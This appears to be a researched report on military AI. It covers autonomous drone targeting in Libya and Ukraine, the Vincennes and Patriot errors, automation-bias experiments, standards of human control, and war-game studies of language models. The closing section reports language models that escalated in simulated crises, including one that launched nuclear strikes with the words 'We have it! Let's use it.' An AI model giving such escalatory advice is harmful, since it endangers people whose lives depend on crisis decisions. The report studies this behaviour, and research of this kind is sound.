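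One could also draw the opposite lesson. Commanders bypassed the warnings that the planning software already gave, and they could bypass a new one too. Maven also helped produce so many targets that checking each one seemed too slow. Albergotti, who thinks AI could have caught the mistake, also worries that reviewers will fail to keep up as AI compiles more targets, and that automation could "make deadly errors at scale".

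A more specific warning might be harder to ignore. Suppose 400 of 1,000 targets carry an alert that the intelligence is old. At two hours each, checking them takes 800 hours, and a commander in a hurry may decide the alerts mean very little. If another ten targets carry an alert that a public map shows a school or clinic at the coordinates, checking those takes 20 hours, and an officer who skips them knows the strike could hit a school or clinic.

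Map checks would still miss some civilian buildings, especially in places with few online records. Officers might also treat the absence of an alert as proof that a target is military and skip the vetting, which would put unlisted clinics in more danger. The check is therefore safest when added to vetting, and an alert should delay the strike until someone has looked at the building. Commanders could dismiss Central Command's old warnings and fire anyway.

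## How do autonomous weapons work, and where are they used?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has activated it. It makes at least part of the choice of target in flight, whereas the missiles that hit the school in Minab flew to coordinates that people had chosen before launch. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles since around 1980. Russia and Ukraine are now testing drones that use cameras to look for targets on land, sometimes in cities.

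### From search area to attack

One of the drones from the earlier example is sent to destroy any missile truck within ten kilometres of the depot. Before take-off, someone loads the boundaries of the search area, a time limit and the kinds of object the drone may attack. Software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System, for example, recognises seven classes of target, including tanks, trucks, cars and infantry, according to The Odessa Journal's *Ukrainians have created an AI for drones that automatically identifies and strikes*. Anyone who leaves "infantry" on such a list decides before take-off that the drone may attack people.

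The drone's camera sends pictures of the search area to a small onboard computer. The software detects an object that stands out from the background, classifies it, and gives the label a score. If the score is above a threshold that people set in advance, the software tracks the object by finding it again in each new frame, so that the drone can steer towards it while both are moving. The drone then dives and its warhead explodes.

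A well-designed drone aborts if it loses track of its target, if the target leaves the search area or if time runs out. An operator with a radio link can also call off the attack. Without a link, the drone can abort only for reasons its engineers thought of. If children walk up to a truck it is targeting and its software has no rule about bystanders, the drone will continue the attack.

The search area also affects how often the drone's targets are correct. As with searches of phone records, false matches make up a larger share when real targets are rare, so the same software is much safer around a remote missile base than in a district full of ordinary lorries.

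### Four weapons compared

| Weapon | What a person fixes beforehand | What the machine does | Can a person stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | When to switch it on, and which speeds and courses count as a threat | Detects, tracks and fires at each incoming object | Yes, within seconds |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | The area and the type of radar signal | Picks a radar and the moment of attack | Not with the original Harpy |
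| Drone with automatic final approach | The individual target, marked on live video | Steers the last stretch | Only while the link works |
| Coordinated group of drones | The mission, and a target or type of target | Divides up tasks, routes and timing | Only while the link works |

The ship's gun has the least time to react. A missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses the roughly 1.5-kilometre range of the American Phalanx gun in five seconds. Its targets are also the easiest to classify, because few harmless objects fly low and straight at a warship at that speed.

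Israel's radar-seeking Harpy can circle for up to nine hours, so it can wait if air-defence crews switch their radars off to hide. In a news article reprinted in Rešlová's law-teaching case study, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn explains why such weapons have worried people less than camera-guided ones. A child in the street does not carry a high-powered radar, he said, but an AI system might mistake the child for a soldier. The Harpy can still kill a child standing next to a radar.

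With automatic final approach, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the software keeps the drone on course if the video feed cuts out. Litnarovych (2026) reports in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* that Ukrainian drones use machine vision this way for the final several hundred metres. As with the earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a person chooses the target but cannot change the decision after the link fails.

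A group of drones also has to divide up the work so that they don't all attack the same target. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) described Ukrainian drones that coordinated an attack and chose its timing themselves, though a person may still have chosen the target. If the drones share one computer vision model, they also share its mistakes, and a false detection by one drone could send the whole group to the wrong place.

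Bondar (2026) reports in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia's V2U drones apparently stay together by recognising visual markings on one another, a method that jamming cannot disrupt. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a more ambitious system, an uncrewed aircraft that was supposed to direct up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia has ever fielded it, and Ukrainian soldiers could not confirm any use of such swarms.

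### Did a drone hunt people in Libya?

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government broke out of Tripoli and drove back troops led by Khalifa Haftar. A year later, a UN panel of experts wrote that the government's side had "hunted down" the retreating troops and their supply convoys from the air. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel called such weapons lethal autonomous systems, programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". News outlets around the world then asked whether killer robots had attacked people for the first time.

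The panel's text does not establish that they had. It attributes the hunt to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", so it is unclear how much of it the Kargu-2 did. The remark about connectivity describes a capability of the drones and does not show whether anyone used it in a particular attack. The panel did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2. Its mention of "significant casualties" comes in a passage about Haftar's air-defence systems, and the government's side was also firing howitzers and rockets in the same offensive.

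The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM had earlier advertised the drone's onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people. Both statements can be true if the software only follows a target that an operator has confirmed. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, answered that the drone could be used that way but that people did not necessarily know whether it had been.

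Kallenborn also pointed out that a Kargu-2 looks the same in either mode, so even a video of the attack would not show which one was used. Investigators would need the drone's memory or a record of its radio traffic, and neither seems to have become public. There is therefore good evidence that such a weapon had reached a battlefield in Libya, but weak evidence that it chose whom to attack there.

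### Automatic final approach in Ukraine

In Ukraine, both sides use AI mainly to guide drones on the final approach to a target. Jammers often protect the vehicles that drones attack, so a pilot can lose control just before impact. Trench Art, a publication that follows the war, reports that AI guidance first came into large-scale use on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

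Satellite navigation is often unreliable over Russian-held territory, so software on the longer-range drones finds the way by comparing roads, rivers and the shape of the land with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). Near the target, the software looks for military equipment in the live video and takes over the steering.

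The most quoted performance figure comes from Breaking Defense (2025), which drew on estimates by Bondar, an analyst at the think tank CSIS, that a drone with AI guidance is three or four times as likely to hit as a remote-controlled one. If one remote-controlled drone in five hits, an army needs five drones per hit without AI guidance and one or two with it. The figure probably depends heavily on the amount of jamming, and it measures whether the drone hit the target the pilot marked, not whether the pilot marked the right one.

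Ukraine had bought about 10,000 such drones by then, or 0.5% of its purchases, although Bondar cautioned that the total might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles moving over uneven ground. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in 2024 and early 2025 both armies had trouble getting machine-learning drones to the front and turned to drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect.

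According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, Ukraine's forces were using more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision by August 2026, and over 200 companies were making drones with AI. The ministry says it wants the technology on every front-line drone. It counts products, not attacks, and its list of AI tools includes image stabilisation, so the figures don't show how many drones finish an attack on their own.

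Ukraine also uses AI to intercept Russia's long-range Shahed drones. Maria Varenikova reported in a New York Times article reposted by JL (2026) that Ukrainian interceptors made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shaheds between November 2025 and June 2026. People are much less likely to object to this use because a Shahed has nobody on board, although falling wreckage can still hurt people.

### Drones that choose their own targets

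Ukrainian developers and officers mostly say a person still decides whom to attack. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with the National Guard called the current stage "task-level autonomy", meaning that the software tracks, navigates and steers. A Ukrainian commander said his drone pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions, according to InternetUA's summary of an Ars Technica article (2026).

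The Ars Technica article *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports an exception. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a single test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a "Terminator" mode to attack any target in a set area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. According to InternetUA, piloted drones sent to check the results found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers. Nobody has produced a video of the attack, and the two sides were fighting hard over Chasiv Yar, so the soldiers could have died from something else.

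The evidence about Russia is stronger. Ukrainian technicians who examined V2U drones found computers powerful enough to recognise targets, but no equipment that would let an operator control the drones. Bondar concluded in April 2026 that the V2U was probably fully autonomous and that Russia kept using it even though it had caused civilian casualties.

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One of them, Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, was running away. Ukrainian officials and drone experts quoted in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) said operators had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely a propane tank. It hit a wall on the way. Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian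 drone with this kind of targeting system killing civilians.

Investigators had several reasons to think that no pilot was involved. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and the group of about six that attacked that day transmitted no radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable would also transmit no radio signals, but the onboard computer provided further evidence. It was an unencrypted Jetson Orin module, which the chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain and code listing the objects the drone had learned to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of module from photographs. Only the Ukrainian side has described the code, but this is still far better evidence than any published about Libya.

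People had chosen a civilian petrol station as the target in Zaporizhzhia, and that choice, not the software, first put civilians in danger. The software then apparently failed to steer round a building. Under the Pentagon's directive, the drone might count as semi-autonomous if the tanks at one chosen station are a "specific target group". The case shows that Russia is using such drones in a city, but it offers little evidence on how often they mistake a civilian for a soldier.

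Ukraine has since tested drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those tests are publicly known. Kryzhanivska (2026) reported in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. That term may mean just navigation without satellites, so those drones may not have selected their own targets. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that Ukrainian intelligence found another Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M cruise missile, but this does not show that the missile selects its own targets either.

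### American, Chinese and Israeli programmes

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, which began in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years and reportedly delivered hundreds. The US Air Force is also developing jet-powered drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril first flew in 2025, and the Air Force has said a person will authorise any use of the drones' weapons.

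China bought Harpy loitering munitions from Israel in the 1990s and now makes its own. In 2019 Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, even for lethal strikes. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. Advertisements and parades are poor evidence of what a weapon can do in combat, as Kronshtadt's swarm showed, and China has not fought a war in which outsiders could examine the wreckage.

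Besides the Harpy, Israel has long used automated defences. Its Iron Dome system calculates where each incoming rocket will land, so crews need not waste interceptors on those that will fall in open country. The Israeli military also reportedly used a coordinated group of drones to find militants in Gaza in May 2021. It has published little about how much of the decision-making was automated.

### Cardboard boxes, debris and decoys

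DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested a detector designed to help infantry squads notice people around them. Eight Marines spent six days helping engineers train it, according to Futurism's *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box*, which draws on a book by the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre. The Marines then placed the machine in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to touch it undetected.

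A DARPA robot failed to detect any of eight Marines trying to evade it, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box while giggling, and another carried branches and pretended to be a tree. The robot had learned to recognise Marines walking normally. People would have noticed the giggling from the box at once.

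That detector is several years old, and today's models learn from far more varied pictures. Engineers could have fixed this fault by adding somersaults and boxes to the training set. But an enemy would then look for something else the set leaves out, and the engineers might learn of it only after the drones had started missing targets.

A drone's surroundings can confuse it even when no one is trying to deceive it. In footage published in January 2024, a Russian Lancet drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved at the last moment into a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The drone may have classified the vehicle correctly and then failed to track it. Snow, smoke or a burnt-out vehicle next to a working one could cause similar mistakes. A drone that loses its target should abort, but an army that doesn't want to waste drones may prefer to let it look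 for another target.

Armies also build decoys. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports the ministry's claim that its neural networks can tell fake Russian equipment from real equipment, but gives no error rate. Making the software stricter would not be enough, because a convincing wooden launcher and a real one under a camouflage net may get similar scores. A threshold that rejects the decoy may therefore also reject the real launcher.

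Automatic systems can also react to each other. During the Gulf War in February 1991, Iraq fired a missile at US warships, and the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses radar. The automatic Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, mistook the chaff for a target and opened fire. Some of its rounds hit the *Missouri*. Both systems had worked roughly as designed, and they belonged to the same navy, which could have tested them together.

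Ukraine can test its interceptors against captured Russian drones, but Russia may have changed the software since they were captured. Kryzhanivska writes that analysts think Russia's recent daytime attacks with jet-powered drones serve partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks. If so, each side's defences are supplying the other with training data. A group of drones that had learned to avoid interceptors might behave in ways that neither army had seen in testing, and over a city some could crash into homes.

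### Which reasons for autonomy require attacks on people?

Defence against massed attack is probably the best reason for autonomy, and it does not require attacks on people. If 300 drones arrive within an hour and each interception occupies a pilot for 15 minutes, the defenders need 75 pilots. If software handles most of the flight and one pilot can oversee five interceptors at once, they need 15. The software in this example only has to recognise drones.

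The need for speed is a good reason to let a ship's gun fire at missiles without human approval, since nobody can assess a missile in five seconds. It is a weaker reason to let a weapon attack soldiers that way, because infantry on foot seldom move so fast that a person has no time to check the image. A drone crew under fire may still feel they don't have that time.

Jamming is the main reason for giving drones autonomy in Ukraine, because it can cut the link between pilot and drone. If the pilot can see the target before the link fails, the drone only needs to fly the final approach automatically, and a fibre-optic cable may keep the link working throughout. A drone needs to select its own target only if nobody can see the target when the link is lost, for example when an army sends drones to search a road 60 kilometres behind the front. Even then, the army could restrict the drones to attacking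 rocket launchers or air-defence radars. The crews inside would still be at risk, but the drones would not target a farmer after mistaking him for an infantryman.

The shortage of operators is the strongest military argument for autonomous weapons that target people. Each pilot can normally fly only one attack drone at a time, and the two armies hunt each other's pilots. If the enemy sends soldiers forward in small groups on foot, a side with too few pilots will want drones that can find infantry without a pilot. Mistakes are also most likely to kill civilians or the army's own troops when drones target people, because a person with a shovel can look much like a person with a rifle, and a wounded soldier can look like one taking cover.

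Supporters of autonomous weapons compare them with unguided shells and bombs, which fall without any check on what is below. Some experts quoted by Kramer would even require weapons to carry AI for that reason. The comparison favours AI when people have already decided on the attack and the software is a last check that can only prevent the explosion. It is much less favourable when the same software searches a wide area for people, because a drone may then attack someone no commander chose as a target.

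In 2021 the ICRC told diplomats that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods and in places without civilians. That description still fits a ship's gun well, but not the drone that flew to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.

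## Does human approval amount to human control?

Officials often respond to worries about autonomous weapons and targeting software by promising that a person will approve every attack. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The problem is older than today's AI. American crews supervising automated air defences shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and a British jet and a US Navy fighter in 2003.

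### The *Vincennes* and the airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft by radar and displays them as symbols on large screens. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony. The US military was investigating itself, but the recordings make the case unusually well documented.

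| | What the system recorded | What crew members believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Only a code that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 13,500 feet when hit | Descending, about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 445 knots |
| Type of aircraft | Nothing, since Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

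The wrong code came from a device that reads the radio signals aircraft send to identify themselves. An operator selected the airliner as it took off, but the device kept reading signals from the area around the airfield until someone adjusted it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. The device probably picked up a military plane on the ground, whose signal carried unusually far in that day's weather. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the airliner's symbol on the large screen.

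Nobody has fully explained the mistake about altitude. A petty officer kept reporting, eventually yelling, that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of an attack unconsciously changes the evidence to fit that belief. He may also have read out the plane's distance, which was decreasing, and others may have mistaken it for the altitude. Three other crew members supported his report, but it is unclear whether they reached that conclusion independently. The 7,800 feet that several people remembered was the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

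The large screens could not display altitude, so officers had to read it from a small display at their own consoles. Captain Rogers's air-defence adviser did not check the one in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men reporting to him. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action, and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. On the *Sides*, a US frigate about 18 miles away, some of the crew thought the plane was an airliner.

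The inquiry's evidence shows that Aegis had the right altitude and code but did not identify the aircraft, and a person entered the F-14 label. The officers mostly trusted their colleagues, and the screen presented a colleague's mistake as fact. Two published accounts do not fit this evidence. People often cite the case as an example of automation bias, and Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the airliner as a fighter and the crew deferred to it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output.

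The inquiry attributed the errors to stress and to crew members' fixation on the threat. It also found weaknesses in the control room's organisation, with an inexperienced officer in an important air-defence post and the captain's adviser also having to handle radio traffic. The Department of Defense investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. They still recommended putting altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft. They recommended no punishment, and held Iran partly responsible for letting an airliner fly towards a battle.

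Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the F-14 label had made a difference. Without it, he wrote, the plane would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. The airliner's pilot therefore had to prove that the plane was harmless by answering warnings on a radio frequency he probably wasn't monitoring. The beliefs of the ship's crew also shaped the Pentagon's first public account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had initially described the plane as diving and outside its air corridor.

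### Patriot and the friendly aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot air-defence system misclassified a British Tornado as a radar-homing missile and an American F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Its crews shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. US Patriot units fired in only 11 engagements during the campaign, and *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) calculates that 18% of them were attacks on friendly aircraft.

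The base rate helps explain this. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. Two fatal mistakes in 41,000 flights is a low rate, about one in 20,000, but they made up almost a fifth of the American engagements because there were so few real missiles.

The board identified three failings. The system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also had weak links to other radars and headquarters, so a crew could be "very much alone". The system ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. Automatic operation suits a heavy missile attack, when people may be too slow, but was a poor fit when many friendly aircraft were flying.

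Hawley, an Army researcher, traces the crews' trust back to decisions others had made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training did not cover this. The Army put inexperienced people in important posts and drilled them in routines. Its own board of inquiry called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the air.

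According to The Register (2004), the British Ministry of Defence also blamed several causes: a failure in the Tornado's identification equipment, the American troops' inexperience and heavy reliance on technology, and their lack of equipment that could have helped them recognise the plane. A crew that doubted Patriot's classification would have had few other ways to check it.

### Experiments with aircraft and advice

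These cases cannot show how often people accept bad advice, because investigators study the occasions when something went wrong. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more pictures in which parts of the aircraft were hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each.

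In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from what they were told was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as thoroughly tested and others as still in training, and randomized whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice, with an estimated chance of 25%, compared with 20% for those who knew least about AI and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they don't measure automation bias directly. Participants had identified only about half of the practice aircraft correctly, so accepting help was often sensible.

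In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a visual guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%), and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Both round totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

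The cadets also paid more attention to the description of the adviser. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds with a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6% with one still in training, while the civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the cadets' better results, but they did not test this. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years later than the civilians.

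The opposite error is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The study reports similar rates for cadets (44.4%, with 229 of 516 rounds counted as rejections) and civilians (45.1%), which would make it far more common than automation bias. These figures are probably too high. The 516 rounds seem to be all the easier ones in which cadets received AI advice, and about half of that advice should have been correct. Cadets would then have kept their answer in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Since they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, the advice probably matched their first answer in many of those rounds. A better measure would count only rounds in which the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong.

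Rejecting good advice can be deadly, as when commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. Training people simply to distrust machines could therefore make things worse.

No comparable experiment with serving targeting officers or intelligence analysts seems to be public. The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets had a reliable guide to the aircraft in front of them, and an officer reviewing a target may not. Better software could also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

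### How many mistakes does review remove?

The value of human approval depends on how many of the wrong targets reviewers catch. If *N* is the number of targets, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, then:

errors remaining = *N·e·*(1 − *c*)

If 5% of 1,000 targets are wrong, reviewers who catch 60% of the 50 errors leave 20, while reviewers who catch 10% leave 45. In either case, an official could truthfully say that a person had approved every strike.

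Reviewing each target for five minutes would take about 83 hours in total. If the review catches 30 errors, that is less than three hours per error, which is a very good use of an officer's time, but if it catches only five, it is almost 17 hours per error. Officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names, and at that rate the whole list would take less than six hours, though Kahn and colleagues think reports of such quick decisions are probably incorrect.

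Extra time helps only if the reviewer has independent information to check the target against. Suppose 80% of the errors come from outdated database entries, and the reviewer's file contains only the entry and material copied from it. The reviewer can then detect at most the other 20%. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten detectable errors would catch 18% of the total and leave 41 of the 50 wrong targets. A perfect reviewer with unlimited time would still leave 40. If the reviewer also had a fresh satellite image and a public map, and these made 80% of the errors detectable, catching nine out of ten of those would remove 72% of the total and leave 14.

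Adding a second reviewer may not solve this problem. Two people who each catch 60% of errors independently would miss eight of the 50 errors. If both read the same file and overlook the same errors, they would miss 20, as one person would. Officers on the *Vincennes* heard several voices agree that the airliner was descending, but this agreement was weak evidence if the other speakers had got the idea from the first.

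More accurate software usually helps, but not if reviewers become much less careful. If the software's error rate falls from 5% to 3% while reviewers go from catching 60% of errors to 10%, the number of wrong targets approved per 1,000 recommendations rises from 20 to 27.

Reviewers can also reject valid targets. If they reject 10% of the 950 valid ones, the military loses or delays 95 attacks. Some of those attacks might have stopped a missile launch, so the military should not judge its reviewers only by how often they reject targets.

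Outsiders can use the number of refusals to detect rubber-stamping. If about 50 targets in 1,000 are wrong and reviewers reject only ten, they cannot have caught more than about 20% of the errors, even if all ten refusals were correct. A military could publish these totals without revealing any target.

### Three standards of control

Diplomats and philosophers have tried to define what a person must contribute beyond pressing a button. Suppose an officer has 30 seconds to decide whether to approve a strike on a food warehouse that the database wrongly lists as a missile depot. The screen shows the label, the coordinates and a recommended bomb. The officer has the authority to refuse but sees no reason to, and approves the strike.

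The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. The group later explained that such control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time for a person to judge and intervene, and someone who is accountable. The warehouse approval fails the information requirement and probably the time requirement. The standard is useful for identifying what an approval lacks, but it does not settle how much information or time is enough.

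The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment when they plan an operation as well as at the moment of attack. This flexibility makes sense for a ship's gun, whose crew cannot assess each incoming missile, but it makes the warehouse case hard to decide. The Pentagon could argue that commanders exercised their judgment when they set the rules for approving targets, and a critic could answer that nobody exercised judgment about this building. The directive does not cover decision-support systems, so it would not apply to this case anyway.

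The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control in 2018. The first, "tracking", requires the whole system of people and machines to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. A commander wants to destroy missiles and spare civilians, so the outcome should change if the building holds rice. In the warehouse case it doesn't, because the officer receives no information about the rice. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for the result. An officer who doesn't know where the label came from may not meet this condition, but the commander who chose the 30-second limit, knowing how old the records were, might.

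Tracking best explains why human approval and human control can each exist without the other. The captain of the *Vincennes* was trained and knew he would answer for his decision, but the airliner's steady climb did not affect what he did. A ship's gun that reliably fires only at missiles could satisfy tracking better, even though nobody approves each shot. The condition is hard to apply to a single case because any system will sometimes miss a relevant fact. But an army can roughly measure how often its process responds to the facts by the share of errors its reviewers catch.

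### What reviewers need, and what review costs

Reviewers most need evidence from outside the record they are checking, such as a new image or a report from someone who has seen the site. They also need enough time to look at it, because a reviewer with 30 seconds and ten documents will probably read only the summary.

Training should include cases in which the machine is wrong. The Defense Science Board, quoted by Hawley, recommended that Patriot crews practise on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Trainers could also measure how well review works by adding false targets to a simulated list and calculating the share that reviewers catch.

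Reviewers must also have the authority to stop an attack, and must not suffer for using it. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might make refusing easier. But in an army, an officer who approves the warehouse can cite the database as justification, while one who holds up 40 strikes in a morning may get a reputation for slowing everyone down. Commanders could reduce this pressure by treating a reasonable refusal as a normal part of the job, even if the target later proves valid.

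Supporters of faster targeting can reply that people also die when review is slow. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the US frigate *Stark* with missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired to defend itself. The *Vincennes* inquiry lists that attack among the influences on Captain Rogers. He still let the airliner come well inside the 20 miles at which he had planned to fire, but in the extra minute or so he received more false reports instead of a reason to stop.

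If 5% of targets are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of the errors, review prevents a mistaken strike on 3% of targets. Suppose a mistaken strike kills as many people as an enemy launcher that escapes. Review then saves lives overall if the delay lets fewer than three targets in 100 escape and kill someone. If reviewers catch only 10% of the errors, the limit falls to one in 200, so careless review is much harder to justify than careful review that takes the same time.

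A five-minute review does almost no harm when the target is a building that has been on a list for years, and 50 reviewers could check 1,000 such targets in under two hours. When a launcher is raising its missile, there may be no time for a useful check. In that case the important human decisions come earlier, when commanders decide which signs identify a launcher, where the weapon may be used and what must stop an attack. Asking an officer to approve the strike in five seconds would add very little to those decisions, and the officer could be blamed for a mistake he or she had no real chance of catching.

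## Does AI advice make escalation more likely?

When two countries are close to war, their leaders have to decide whether to threaten, attack or back down, and a bad choice can kill far more people than a badly chosen target in a single strike. A language model can summarise the intelligence for such a decision and draft the options. Nobody can safely test this advice in a real crisis, so researchers have models play war games. In several of these games the models readily turned to nuclear weapons, but how readily depended a great deal on the rules and wording of the game.

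### Eight countries, 14 days and 27 actions

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues built one of the first such games. Copies of one model play eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals, for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy reads a description of the situation, writes private reasoning and picks up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranges from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. It can also send messages to the other countries. Another model then describes the consequences, and the next day begins. The researchers did not tell the models that the game was a simulation.

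Each action changes a country's escalation score. De-escalation counts −2, an ordinary action 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violent escalation 28 and nuclear escalation 60. These values follow the formula 2^*x* − 4, for *x* from 1 to 6. Five acts of non-violent escalation count as much as one nuclear attack, so a very tense world and one in which a city has been destroyed can have the same average score. It therefore helps to look at the counts of each kind of action as well.

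Five models played ten games in each of three scenarios. All of them escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In some games the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never took a nuclear action. GPT-3.5 did so in 0.21% of its actions. Because the eight countries take hundreds of actions in two weeks, this came to an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per game. GPT-4-Base averaged about 20 per game and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." This version of GPT-4 had not been through the later training that makes chatbots safer and better at following instructions.

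### Models against experts

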